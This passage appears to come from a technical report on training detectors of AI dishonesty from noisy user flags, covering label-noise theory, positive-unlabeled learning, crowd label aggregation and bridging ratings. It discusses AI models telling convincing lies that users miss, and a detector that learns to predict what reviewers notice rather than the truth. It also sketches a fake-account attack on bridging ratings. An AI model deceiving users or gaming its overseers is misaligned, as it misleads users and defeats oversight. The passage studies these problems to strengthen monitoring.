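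Noisy labels leave one threshold, 50%, unchanged if each case's chance of a wrong label is below one half and doesn't depend on whether the case is really good or bad. A 50% threshold on the noisy labels then gives the same decisions as a 50% threshold on the true labels. Menon and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a detector's excess error on the true labels is at most its excess error on the noisy labels divided by 1 − 2e, where e is the highest chance of a wrong label in any case. User flags don't meet the condition, since users miss 96% of convincing lies.

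Even under that condition, the ranking can still be wrong. In one of Menon and colleagues' counterexamples, a conversation's chance of being mislabeled is half its chance of being dishonest. A conversation with a 90% chance of being dishonest then gets a flag 54% of the time, and one with a 75% chance gets a flag 56% of the time.

They prove that the ranking does survive noise they call boundary-consistent. The error rates may depend on the case only through a score that orders cases correctly, and they must be highest for the most doubtful cases and fall off on both sides. The miss rate minus the false-flag rate must also not increase as cases become more likely to be bad. Without this last condition, the ranking can fail. Suppose users miss nothing and wrongly flag 40% of honest conversations, but only among those with less than a 50% chance of being dishonest. Users then flag a conversation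 with a 49% chance 69% of the time, but one with a 51% chance only 51% of the time.

Boundary-consistent noise is a plausible model of paid annotators, who make most of their mistakes on borderline cases. It fits user flags poorly because users can also miss clear-cut cases. For example, anyone who looks up an invented court case will see that it doesn't exist, but if it sounds real, nothing prompts the user to look it up.

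### What methods for systematic errors assume

Extending loss correction to use separate error rates for every case is impractical, because the rates are too hard to estimate accurately. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020) point out in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* that the number of unknown rates grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

They also analyze peer loss to show what happens if a developer ignores the differences. This loss takes the ordinary penalty and subtracts the penalty for a randomly chosen case paired with an unrelated random label. Under it, a group of cases with error rates a and b has an effective weight of 1 − a − b. With false flags close to zero, a convincing lie in the example would count about one twenty-third as much as an obvious one, so training would give little weight to the lies that users are worst at catching.

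Their remedy estimates a few covariances between the error rates and the true label, and uses them to turn the problem into one with constant error rates. But estimating the covariances first requires a sample selection method to pick out probably correct labels, and the previous section showed that selection can fail badly when misbehavior is rare. Their error bound for uncorrected peer loss also contains the term 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of bad cases. For p = 1% that term is 0.98, so the bound allows nearly every prediction to be wrong.

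*Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) avoids estimating error rates. Its method adds a term to the loss that rewards confident predictions, then removes suspect examples as training proceeds. With two classes, it keeps an example only if the detector gives that example's label a probability above one half. The paper proves that the method will not discard a correct label if the detector's prediction for that case is already better than a random guess. To keep the 30 correct flags on convincing lies, the detector must therefore already rate those conversations as more likely dishonest than not. A detector trained on flags starts by rating such conversations as more likely honest, since 770 of the 800 convincing lies have no flag.

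### Missing flags as unlabeled data

Reviewers can at least remove the false flags. Checking all 695 flagged conversations would take about 160 hours at 14 minutes each, and would confirm 200 lies. If the developer returns the 495 cleared conversations to the unflagged pile, the data consist of 200 confirmed lies and 99,800 unlabeled conversations, 800 of which are lies. This is the standard setup for learning from positive and unlabeled data.

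The check corrects much of the error in the example. Refusals no longer carry flags, so a perfect learner scores them at zero and ranks all the lies above them. Some errors remain because the content of a conversation often leaves doubt about whether it contains a lie. A conversation with a 30% chance of containing an obvious lie would score 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255, well above the 0.0375 for one that certainly contains a convincing lie.

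To recover probabilities as well, Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that every positive case has the same chance r of getting a label. With no false flags, the relation between flags and dishonesty reduces to

P(bad | case) = P(flag | case) / r.

If users reported every lie at the same 20% rate, all lies would score 0.2, and dividing by 0.2 would give the correct probability of 1. This correction works only if the developer removes the false flags first. Otherwise, a developer who knows that 1% of conversations are dishonest and sees flags on 0.695% would conclude that users report 69.5% of lies.

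The same correction works during training. With r = 0.2, each confirmed lie represents five lies, four of which are still in the unlabeled pile. The developer therefore counts each unlabeled conversation as good with weight 1, and counts each confirmed lie both as bad with weight 5 and as good with weight −4.

These negative weights bring back the memorization problem from loss correction. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) estimate the total penalty on honest conversations as the penalty for calling all unlabeled conversations good, minus the four shares for each confirmed lie. The true total cannot be negative, so they set any negative estimate to zero, which removes the reward for further memorization. The developer still has to supply r or, equivalently, the proportion of bad cases.

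The reporting rate can't be determined from flags alone. The same 200 confirmed lies could come from 1,000 lies at a 20% reporting rate or from 400 at a 50% rate. Bekker and colleagues review the assumptions that researchers add to estimate the rate, the strongest of which is that honest and dishonest cases never overlap. Under all of these assumptions, researchers attribute as many missing labels as possible to low reporting by choosing the lowest reporting rate that fits the data. If some conversations are certainly dishonest, that rate is the highest predicted probability of a flag for any conversation. This method gives the right answer when every lie has the same 20% chance of being reported.

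### When reporting depends on content

With the systematic flags, the lowest constant reporting rate that fits is 85%, because that is how often users flag obvious lies. The developer then estimates 200 / 0.85 ≈ 235 lies, which misses about 765 of the 1,000. This is the highest estimate that a constant reporting rate allows.

Learning the correct average rate from another source doesn't solve the problem. With r = 0.2, the 170 confirmed obvious lies count as 850 and the 30 confirmed convincing ones count as 150. The total of 1,000 is correct, but the detector trains as if there were more than four times the actual number of obvious lies and less than a fifth of the actual number of convincing ones.

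Bekker and colleagues replace r with a propensity score r(x), the chance that users flag a bad case with content x. If r(x) is known, the weights become 1/r(x) and 1 − 1/r(x), and the average penalty is again correct. Each confirmed obvious lie then counts as 1.2 lies and each convincing one as 26.7, which restores the true numbers of 200 and 800. The estimate is also less stable. The number of flags on convincing lies has a standard deviation of about 5, so the estimate of 800 has a standard deviation of about 140.

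The harder problem is finding r(x). Flags reveal only the product

P(flag | case) = r(x) × P(bad | case),

and infinitely many pairs of factors give the same product. Perhaps all 800 conversations in the "convincing" group are lies, of which users report 3.75%. Or perhaps only 35 of them are lies, of which users report 85%, and the other 765 are honest. Both possibilities produce the same conversations and the same 30 flags, so neither more flags nor a larger detector can distinguish them. A developer needs trusted labels from that group, or an assumption about how people report.

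Bekker and colleagues assume that reporting depends on fewer features than the true label does. Suppose the flag button is easy to find on a computer and hidden in a menu on a phone, and that nothing else affects reporting. The developer can then separate the two groups and treat the reporting rate as constant within each, but still needs one of the assumptions that identify a constant rate.

When there are many such features, they train a detector and a model of reporting together. The procedure alternates between estimating how likely each unlabeled case is to be bad and refitting both models to those estimates. They tested it on eight datasets, adding two or four artificial features that set the reporting rate between 0.2 and 0.8. It ranked cases significantly better than two methods that assume a constant rate. Treating all unlabeled cases as negative also sometimes beat the constant-rate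 methods, because those methods were designed to find the right number of positives but searched the wrong parts of the data.

These tests favored the method, because it was told which features affected reporting. Positives also made up 11% to 55% of each dataset, compared with 1% in the example. More importantly, the separation of features is hard to defend for lies. A convincing lie is reported less often because its content is fluent and plausible, and a detector has to read that same content to judge whether the answer is a lie. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for needing case-by-case reporting rates or overly restrictive assumptions, and proposes a more general assumption. Some assumption is still necessary, because the flags are consistent with both 235 lies and 1,000.

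### When a detector corrects its labels

So far we have assumed that the detector is an ideal learner that reproduces every flag rate exactly. A real detector usually starts from a pretrained language model, which makes some patterns much easier to learn than others. If the truth is easier to learn than the labelers' mistakes, the detector can be more accurate than its labels.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) study this effect in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where a stronger student trains on labels from a single teacher, which can be a simple rule or a weak model. The teacher may abstain on some texts, but it always gives the same text the same label, so there is no random error to average out. They call it pseudolabel correction when the student has a lower error rate than the teacher on the texts the teacher labeled, and coverage expansion when the student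 does well on texts where the teacher abstained.

Their example is a rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can give those two words large weights and ignore all others. It then reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, and has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. A student built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents sentences with similar meanings by similar numbers, cannot easily isolate the two words. To fit most of the labels, it has to use the general tone of the review.

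The formal condition is that the student usually gives the same label to neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same text, and that wrongly labeled texts have enough correctly labeled neighbors. More precisely, for any sufficiently large set that makes up a fraction u of the correctly labeled texts, the set's neighbors must include at least a fraction c × u of the wrongly labeled texts. A student that gets the correctly labeled texts right will then tend to get their wrongly labeled neighbors right too, and it can copy the teacher's mistakes only by making new ones on neighboring texts.

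If the teacher is wrong on a fraction α of a class, with α below one half, and the student gives neighbors the same label everywhere, the theorem says that

student's true error ≤ student's disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5c).

Without the neighbor condition, the last term would be α. When c is above two-thirds, the term is negative, so the student's true error must be lower than its disagreement with the labels. The full theorem adds a penalty for texts where the student's prediction is inconsistent with its predictions on neighboring texts, and another version requires only that the prediction match those on most neighbors.

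Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDB film reviews, counting which of the two words appeared more often. The results below are the worst of five training runs.

| True class | Measured c | Rule's error | Student's error | Student's error where the rule abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected the rule on negative reviews but not on positive ones, consistent with the measured values of c. The experiment covered one rule and one dataset, and the search for the worst-case c was heuristic. Measuring c also requires knowing which labels are wrong, so a developer cannot check the condition from flags alone.

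This theorem does not cover user flags, because treating a missing flag as an "honest" label mislabels 80% of lies. The idea of neighbors still helps explain what a detector will do with them. Suppose each kind of conversation in the example has neighbors mainly of its own kind. Since 85% of refusals have no flag, a detector that makes yes-or-no decisions by majority calls them all honest, which corrects 450 false flags. It also calls every convincing lie honest, because 96% of those have no flag. Compared with the user flags, the detector reduces wrong labels from 1,295 to 800 and raises precision from 29% to 100%, but recall stays at 20%.

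Other theoretical work suggests a similar division between errors that a student can average out and errors that it inherits. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes a teacher and a student that both use ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the teacher fits noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can often do better. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the optimum, a ridge student can never beat the teacher. But a student with a better-suited form of penalty can outperform even an optimally tuned teacher. In a nonlinear model, a student can learn an easy part of the task from the teacher while retaining a hard part from pretraining.

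### When it predicts the reviewer instead

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, raises the opposite worry, that a capable learner will predict the reviewer's verdict instead of the truth. A detector could follow the rule "Is this dishonest?" or the rule "Would the reviewer call this dishonest?" If the training cases were easy enough for reviewers to judge them all correctly, both rules fit the data equally well, so the labels don't determine which one the detector learns. The rules differ only on later cases that fool the reviewers.

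User flags are worse because training on them favors the wrong rule. In the running example, a detector that identifies lies perfectly but has no other information about what users flag minimizes its loss by predicting a 20% chance of a flag for every lie and 0.5% for every other conversation. Its total cross-entropy loss over the 100,000 conversations is about 3,620, compared with about 1,870 for the perfect predictor of flags. It could therefore cut its loss by almost half by also learning what users notice and resent. Collecting more flags only makes this advantage easier to detect during training.

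There is some evidence that students copy their teachers. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, describe experiments from 2023 in which GPT-4 learned from labels produced by the much weaker GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered most of the performance it would have reached with human labels. It did less well on chess puzzles and on predicting human preferences, and it sometimes learned to mimic GPT-2.

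However, a student that can copy its teacher's errors does not always do so. In Wu and Sahai's mathematical model, the student can reproduce the teacher's labels perfectly, and those labels are barely better than random guesses. Depending on the setting, the student's accuracy ends up either at chance or almost perfect, and in some settings it rises from chance to almost perfect as the student trains on more of the teacher's labels. The student succeeds because its pretrained features emphasize the true pattern more than the teacher's do. The model assumes idealized Gaussian data and a linear student, and the teacher's errors come from having too few training examples, not from deliberately misleading ones.

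Whether a detector corrects or copies the labelers' mistakes depends on whether it can fit them without making additional errors elsewhere. Suppose the detector's features separate refusals from other answers but do not distinguish obvious lies from convincing ones. The detector then gives all 1,000 lies a score of 0.20, because 200 of them were flagged. Refusals still get 0.15, so every lie ranks above every refusal. A detector that can also tell the two kinds of lie apart lowers its total loss from about 2,160 to about 1,870, but it puts the convincing lies back below the refusals.

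A more capable pretrained model can therefore help or hurt the detector. It may represent all lies in a similar way, so that a detector trained on flags for obvious lies also catches convincing ones. It may also represent more precisely what a user would notice, which makes it easier for the detector to learn to predict flags instead of lies. Limiting how closely the detector fits the flags favors the first outcome if dishonesty is the more prominent feature. Adding features that reflect what the AI system was doing, and not only how its answer reads, might help for the same reason. The next section covers the further evidence that several flaggers with different blind spots would provide. With flags from a single crowd, a developer can only find out which rule the detector learned by testing it on convincing lies and unwelcome truths that have trusted labels.

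## Theory: combining many flaggers and rules into one label

When several people see the same output, a developer can compare their flags. In the running example, users flag 20% of dishonest outputs and 0.5% of honest ones, so by Bayes' rule one flag multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 40. The odds rise from 1:99 to 40:99, which raises the chance of dishonesty from 1% to 29%. If a second user judges independently and also flags the output, the odds rise to 1,600:99, or a 94% chance. If the second user copies the first, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 29%.

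Even occasional copying causes large errors. Suppose the second user sometimes copies the first user's decision and otherwise judges independently.

| How often the second user copies | Chance of dishonesty after two flags |
|---|---|
| Never | 94% |
| 1% of the time | 85% |
| 10% of the time | 52% |
| Always | 29% |

If two users flag independently, both would wrongly flag only two or three of the 99,000 honest conversations. If one user copies the other 10% of the time, that number rises to about 52, nearly as many as the 56 dishonest conversations that both users flag.

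This is why vote counting fails when flaggers coordinate. If ten members of a forum agree to report an honest answer, a developer who treats their flags as independent will calculate odds of about 100 trillion to one that the answer is dishonest. The flags are evidence only that the forum dislikes the answer. The platform records discussed later show that mass reporting does happen.

The absence of a flag is also evidence when the developer knows who saw the output. Each user who reads a conversation without flagging it multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 0.8/0.995, or about 0.8. If 20 independent users read a public post and only one flags it, the chance of dishonesty is 0.64%, down from 1% before anyone read it.

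In logarithms, the calculation is a weighted vote. The score starts at −4.6 (the logarithm of 1/99), each flag adds 3.7, and each silent reader subtracts 0.2. A simple majority vote weights flags and silences equally. With five independent readers per conversation, a majority flags only 5.8% of the lies, fewer than one reader alone. The weighted vote needs only two flags out of five, so it catches 26% of the lies, and 91% of its alarms are correct.

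### Learning who is reliable without an answer key

Weighted voting requires each person's error rates, which a developer could measure by comparing that person's votes with the correct labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate these rates when nobody knows the correct labels. It applied the method to medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently.

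Their model gives each observer a confusion matrix, a table of how often that observer gives each answer for each true class. It assumes that observers err independently once the true class is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that this is a naive Bayes model. If the developer knows the matrices and how common each class is, Bayes' rule gives the most probable label. The remaining task is to estimate them, which the method does by alternating between two steps:

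1. Start with provisional labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate each observer's error rates by comparing their votes with the provisional labels.
3. Use those error rates and Bayes' rule to compute each case's probability of being bad.
4. Treat these probabilities as the new provisional labels, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable under the model as before.

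Suppose three reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations, half of which are dishonest. Reviewer A is right 95% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, on honest and dishonest conversations alike, but the developer doesn't know this. On average, their votes fall into these groups:

| Votes | Conversations | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 535 | 532 |
| A disagrees with B and C | 85 | 28 |
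| B disagrees with A and C | 145 | 133 |
| C disagrees with A and B | 235 | 228 |

The majority is right in 921 cases, fewer than A's 950. The developer sees only the first two columns.

In the first round, A agrees with the majority 91.5% of the time, B 85.5% and C 76.5%. If these were their true accuracies, B and C would be right in 64% of the cases where they outvote A. The developer therefore counts each of those 85 cases as 64% for B and C and 36% for A, then estimates the accuracies again. A falls to 91.1%, but B drops to 83.1% and C to 72.2%, because each of them often disagrees with the other two. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". Here, the probability that B and C are right against A falls below one half on the fourth pass. The estimates continue toward 95%, 80% and 70%, where the method chooses A's label in all 85 disputes and gets 950 labels right.

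User flags are harder to combine this way. In most private chats, only one person can flag the conversation, so there is no agreement to measure. Public posts have many readers, but each reader has two unknown error rates, one for each class. A user who reads 200 conversations in the running example will see about two lies, which is too few to estimate how often that user reports lies. The developer would have to pool users into groups or assume in advance what users' error rates typically are.

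### Rules that vote or abstain

Automatic rules avoid the shortage of votes because a developer can run every rule on every conversation. In *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), an expert writes these rules, called labeling functions. One rule votes on whether a medical text says that a chemical causes a disease. It votes yes if the chemical comes before the word "causes" and the disease comes after it, votes no if the two are swapped, and otherwise abstains.

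For dishonesty, one rule might vote "bad" when an answer cites a court case that is missing from a legal database. Another might vote "good" when every quotation in the answer matches a document the user supplied. A third might use a language model to check whether the answer contradicts the system's activity log.

Snorkel then fits a label model, a statistical model that estimates the rules' accuracies from their agreements and disagreements. This model gives each case a probability instead of a yes-or-no label, and the developer trains the final detector on those probabilities, which preserve information about how trustworthy each label is. Ratner and colleagues give the example of an accurate rule that covers few cases and a weak rule that covers many. If the developer uses the accurate rule's label where there is one and the weak rule's label elsewhere, and treats all labels alike, the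 expected accuracy of the training labels is 60.3%, barely better than the weak rule's.

Letting a rule abstain allows it to be precise without covering every answer. If an answer cites a court case that can't be found, that is good evidence that the model invented the case. An answer with no citations may be honest or dishonest, so the rule should abstain on it. With user flags, reading an answer without flagging it counts as a weak vote for "honest", but a user who never saw the answer has abstained. If a platform records flags but not views, its data can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

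### Accuracy from pairwise agreement

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate sources' accuracies without repeated rounds of estimation. The method codes each vote as +1 for "bad" and −1 for "good", and codes the truth the same way. The average product of a source's vote and the truth, a, equals 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

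If two sources err independently, the average product of their votes equals the product of their a-values. That average can be computed without knowing the truth, because it is simply the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. Three sources give three equations in three unknowns, and the solution for the first source is

a₁ = √(agreement₁₂ × agreement₁₃ / agreement₂₃),

where each "agreement" is the average product for that pair.

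In the earlier example, A and B agree on 77% of conversations, A and C on 68%, and B and C on 62%. The average products are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24. For A, the formula gives √(0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24) = 0.9, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

Fu and colleagues code each abstention as +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that it adds nothing to the average product.

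A developer with only two sources needs other information to estimate their accuracies, because one agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies. For example, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the Dawid-Skene method to labels from two language models, but it uses 400 human labels to set the starting values and assumes in advance that each model is right more often than wrong. Even with three sources, agreement rates cannot show whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong, because three reviewers who reversed all their votes would agree with each other just as often. Fu and colleagues resolve this by assuming that sources are better than random on average.

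Independence is the critical assumption. If reviewer C is replaced by someone who copies B, A agrees with each of the other two 77% of the time, and they always agree with each other. The average products are 0.54, 0.54 and 1, so the formula gives B and the copier an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 77%. The formula therefore ranks A last, even though A is the best reviewer. This error is more dangerous than a miscounted vote because the developer would also apply the inflated accuracy to B's votes on other conversations.

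Snorkel can estimate correlations between rules and adjust for them, and Fu and colleagues let the developer specify which sources depend on each other. This is feasible for a dozen rules written by one team, but coordinated users don't tell the developer that they are working together, and they can use new accounts when the old ones lose influence.

### Comparisons with majority vote

Ratner and colleagues found that estimating the rules' accuracies improved the final model's performance by 5.81% on average over unweighted votes. Fu and colleagues' label model matched or exceeded earlier ones on three benchmark datasets and four video tasks, with gains of up to 4.9 points of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

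Lang and colleagues are more skeptical, citing benchmark results in which most methods for combining rules do not significantly outperform majority vote once the final classifier has been trained. This is plausible because weights matter only when votes conflict. If most cases have a single vote, every method with positive weights labels those cases identically. If many independent and fairly accurate sources vote on every case, the majority is nearly always right. Ratner and colleagues reached a similar practical conclusion and built a component that predicts whether a label model is worth fitting or majority vote is enough. Its predictions of the gain were off by 2.16 accuracy points on average.

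Training the final classifier can also correct some errors in the combined labels, as explained in the previous section. Lang and colleagues criticize Fu and colleagues' guarantee because it doesn't reflect this correction. In a simple example where 10% of the labels are wrong, the guarantee allows a trained classifier to be wrong on 36% of the same cases.

Majority vote is therefore a sensible baseline for rules that can vote both ways, but a poor one for user flags, because most users don't flag even lies.

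### Ratings from users nobody trusts

Websites faced the problem of unreliable accusations long before chatbots. Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, designed a method in 2011 for finding abusive posts from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when both the posts and the raters are of unknown quality. They assume the following:

- Every post is either good or bad, so ratings are right or wrong and not a matter of taste.
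- Each rater is right with a fixed probability, which may be below one half and is the same for good and bad posts.
- Raters err independently.
- The site knows one rater who is right more than half the time, though it need not know how much more.

The last assumption determines the overall sign. Without it, the same ratings could come from a world where most raters are right or from one where every post's quality is reversed and most raters are wrong.

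The algorithm arranges the ratings in a matrix U, with a row for each post and a column for each rater, using +1 for thumbs-up and −1 for thumbs-down. It then multiplies U by its transpose. Each entry of the result is the number of raters who gave two posts the same rating minus the number who gave them different ratings. On average, this difference is positive if both posts are good or both are bad, and negative if one is good and the other is bad.

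In mathematical terms, let q be the list of true qualities (+1 or −1), n the number of raters, and K the sum of their competences, where a rater who is right with probability p has competence (2p − 1)². The expected value of the product is

K × qqᵀ + (n − K) × I,

where qqᵀ is the table of products of true qualities and I is the identity matrix. The top eigenvector of this matrix, the direction it stretches most, is exactly q. The algorithm therefore computes the top eigenvector of the observed matrix and uses the sign of each entry as the label. If the resulting labels disagree with the trusted rater more often than they agree, it reverses all of them.

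Ghosh and colleagues prove that the share of mislabeled posts shrinks toward zero as raters and posts increase. The first term of their bound falls roughly with the square root of the number of raters times their average competence, and the second with the number of posts times average competence. A rater who is right 95% of the time has a competence of 0.81, one who is right 60% of the time has 0.04, and one who rates at random has zero. A troll who is wrong 95% of the time also has a competence of 0.81, because the algorithm can learn to invert the troll's ratings.

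The bound is pessimistic for small sites. In simulations with 5,000 posts and 1,000 raters, who rated 5% of the posts on average, the error rate fell to zero once average competence reached 0.3.

Collusion weakens the guarantee. If some raters coordinate all their ratings to do as much harm as possible, the bound grows by six times the ratio of colluders to honest raters, divided by the honest raters' average competence. With one colluder for every 100 honest raters, the bound rises by 17 percentage points if honest raters are right 80% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, it rises by 150 points and guarantees nothing, though the actual harm may be much smaller than the bound allows.

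Colluders can also rate honestly for months to earn trust and then vote together on a single post. In the optimal weighted vote, a rater with 95% accuracy has about seven times the weight of one with 60%. Ghosh and colleagues show that a large crowd still labels the post correctly with high probability if the colluders are few compared with the honest raters' total competence. The next section covers later experiments in which researchers tried to remove trolls from chatbot feedback.

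The method needs real thumbs-up ratings, not just a flag button. Users in the running example stay silent on 80% of lies. If a developer counts silence as a thumbs-up, any two conversations, even a lie and an honest one, get the same rating more often than not. All the expected entries are then positive, so the top eigenvector has the same sign everywhere and the algorithm labels every conversation honest.

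### Why agreement across camps counts for more

Many ratings depend on taste or politics. Community Notes, a program on the social network X, lets users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note on the post only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, an approach called bridging.

The method fits a simple formula to a large and mostly empty table of users and notes:

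predicted rating = average + user's leniency + note's intercept + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

This is called matrix factorization because it approximates the table with a few numbers for each row and column. The program estimates users' viewpoints from their ratings, without asking about their politics, so two users who usually rate the same notes as helpful get similar numbers. Fitting minimizes the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on large numbers. The penalty is heavier on the intercepts than on the viewpoints, so fitting attributes a note's popularity to its raters' viewpoints where it can. The note's intercept measures the remaining support, which is roughly the rating the note would get from a user midway between the camps.

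If the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and we ignore the penalties and differences in leniency, the note's intercept plus the overall average equals the unweighted average of the two camps' rates, regardless of how many people from each camp voted.

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from camp 1 | 72 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Helpful ratings from camp 2 | 2 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
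| Share of all ratings | 74% | 65% |
| Average of the two camps | 50% | 65% |

Vote counting prefers note P, but bridging prefers note Q.

The opening calculation shows why this makes sense. Members of one camp share news sources and grievances, so they tend to make the same errors. In the extreme case, ten flags from one camp provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of dishonesty stays at 29%. If the other camp errs independently, adding one flag from it raises the chance to 94%.

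A developer could apply the same formula to flags on public AI outputs, where the intercept would measure how often both camps flag an output. If a politician's supporters report every unflattering answer, the viewpoint terms account for most of those flags. However, a lie that flatters the politician may also draw flags from only one camp. If 40% of one camp and none of the other flag an answer, its average across the two camps is 20% whether the answer is a partisan lie or an unwelcome truth. Bridging therefore misses some correct accusations to filter out partisan ones. It also needs readers from both camps, which rules out private chats and leaves many public posts undecided.

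Bridging can also give a few fake accounts more influence. Suppose an attacker creates ten accounts, has them rate like camp 2 for a while, and then uses them to rate note P as helpful. The overall share of helpful ratings rises only from 74% to 76%. But camp 2's rate rises from 2 of 20 to 12 of 30, which lifts the average of the two camps from 50% to 65%, the same as note Q's. The attack is most effective where one camp has cast few votes. A platform can make it harder by requiring a long rating history or by checking whether accounts act together.

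### When the whole crowd makes the same mistake

Honest and independent people can still make the same mistakes, because some cases fool nearly everyone. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, criticize the Dawid-Skene model for adjusting only for raters' error rates, and add item-level effects, including each case's difficulty.

Of the four kinds of conversation in the previous section, users flag 85% of obvious lies, 15% of unwelcome refusals, 3.75% of convincing lies and almost none of the other honest conversations. If two users judge each conversation separately, both flag about 213 conversations. Only 68% of those are dishonest, compared with the 94% expected if errors were random, because refusals annoy both users. Both users flag only about one of the 800 convincing lies.

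Adding more users does not solve the problem. Suppose thousands of independent users read every conversation and the developer fits a two-class Dawid-Skene model, which finds the two groups that best explain the flags. With these rates, one group contains the 4,000 conversations that people complain about, made up of both kinds of lie and the refusals, and the other contains the rest. This split fits the flags much better than the split between honest and dishonest conversations does. If the developer labels the group of 4,000 dishonest, three-quarters of it will be honest refusals.

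Bridging has the same limitation. If both camps flag 15% of refusals and 3.75% of convincing lies, refusals get the higher intercept. Modeling item difficulty can show the developer that users disagree about these conversations, but the flags don't indicate which ones contain lies.

### Two worlds with identical data

Li and Cai (2026) state this limit as a theorem in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They study numerical scores and ask how much weight each source should get when a simple detector learns from a weighted mixture of several sources. The detector can represent only some features of a case, and training gives it the best approximation to the mixture that those features allow.

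In their example, each case has three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. For instance, u could be whether an answer sounds confident, z whether it is long, and v a fact outside the conversation. The detector can use u and z but not v. Two sources give these scores:

- Source 1: 2u + z + v
- Source 2: −2u + z − v

The true score could be u/2 + v (the plus world) or its negative, −u/2 − v (the minus world). The sources give the same scores in both worlds, so the developer cannot tell which one is real, even with unlimited unlabeled data.

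If source 1 has weight t and source 2 has weight 1 − t, the v terms drop out and the detector learns (4t − 2)u + z. Its mean squared error is

- 2 + (4t − 5/2)² in the plus world, lowest at t = 5/8
- 2 + (4t − 3/2)² in the minus world, lowest at t = 3/8.

| | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1's own error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Source 2's own error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Best weights for sources 1 and 2 | 5/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 5/8 |

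A developer who uses the plus world's weights in the minus world adds 1 to the detector's error. Equal weights add 1/4 in either world. Li and Cai prove that, without clean labels, no method can guarantee a smaller expected loss than equal weights in the worse of the two worlds. The developer also can't tell whether training helps. In the plus world, a detector trained on source 1 alone has an error of 4.25, which is worse than source 1 itself. In the minus world, the detector's error is 8.25, which is better than source 1.

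Comparing sources can reveal how their errors differ, but not an error they share. Each source's score is the truth plus that source's error, so if the truth changes by some amount and every source's error changes by the opposite amount, all the scores stay the same. Fu and colleagues can recover accuracies from agreement only because they assume that shared errors don't exist, and no one can fully check that assumption with unlabeled data.

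### The most accurate source may be a worse teacher

In both worlds, the more accurate source also trains the better detector, but this isn't always true. Li and Cai split each source's error into a part that the detector learns and a part that it filters out because its features can't represent it.

Their proof uses two sources whose errors are unrelated to each other. With one choice of numbers, they look like this:

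| | Learnable error | Filtered error | Source's total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source X | 0.1 | 9 | 9.1 |
| Source Y | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

X is like a careless rater whose mistakes are unrelated to the detector's inputs, and Y is like a careful rater who slightly dislikes refusals. Y is about eight times as accurate, but a detector trained on X inherits only a tenth as much error as one trained on Y. Weights chosen to make the combined labels as accurate as possible give Y 89% of the weight, and a detector trained on those labels inherits an error of 0.80. That error falls to 0.09 with the best weights for the detector, which give X 91%.

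So a developer who ranks flaggers by accuracy may prefer people with small systematic errors to people with large random ones. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a source's accuracy and its value as a teacher was 0.34 when errors had structure and 0.70 when they were spread evenly in all directions. They did not test this on real data, and their theory covers only squared error and linear detectors, such as a linear final layer on a fixed language model.

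### How many clean labels close the gap

In the two-worlds example, one correct label is enough to tell the worlds apart, because the true score always has opposite signs in them. In general, the developer needs to estimate how the truth lines up with the differences between the detectors that would result from training on each source. With m sources, at most m − 1 of these differences are independent, however many features the detector has.

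With clean labels, coded as +1 and −1, for n randomly chosen cases, Li and Cai's method has an expected loss from imperfect weights of at most (m − 1)/n, where m is the number of sources. Li and Cai prove that in the worst case no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. With five sources and 400 clean labels, the bound is 0.01. At 14 minutes per conversation, 400 labels take about 93 hours.

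Fewer labels are needed if each source's error is uncorrelated with what the detector would learn from every other source. With three or more sources, the agreements between them then determine everything needed except one number, and the bound falls to 1/n. For the same guarantee of 0.01, 100 labels are enough, regardless of the number of sources. Ordinary independence between the sources' errors does not imply this condition, and it cannot be verified with unlabeled data.

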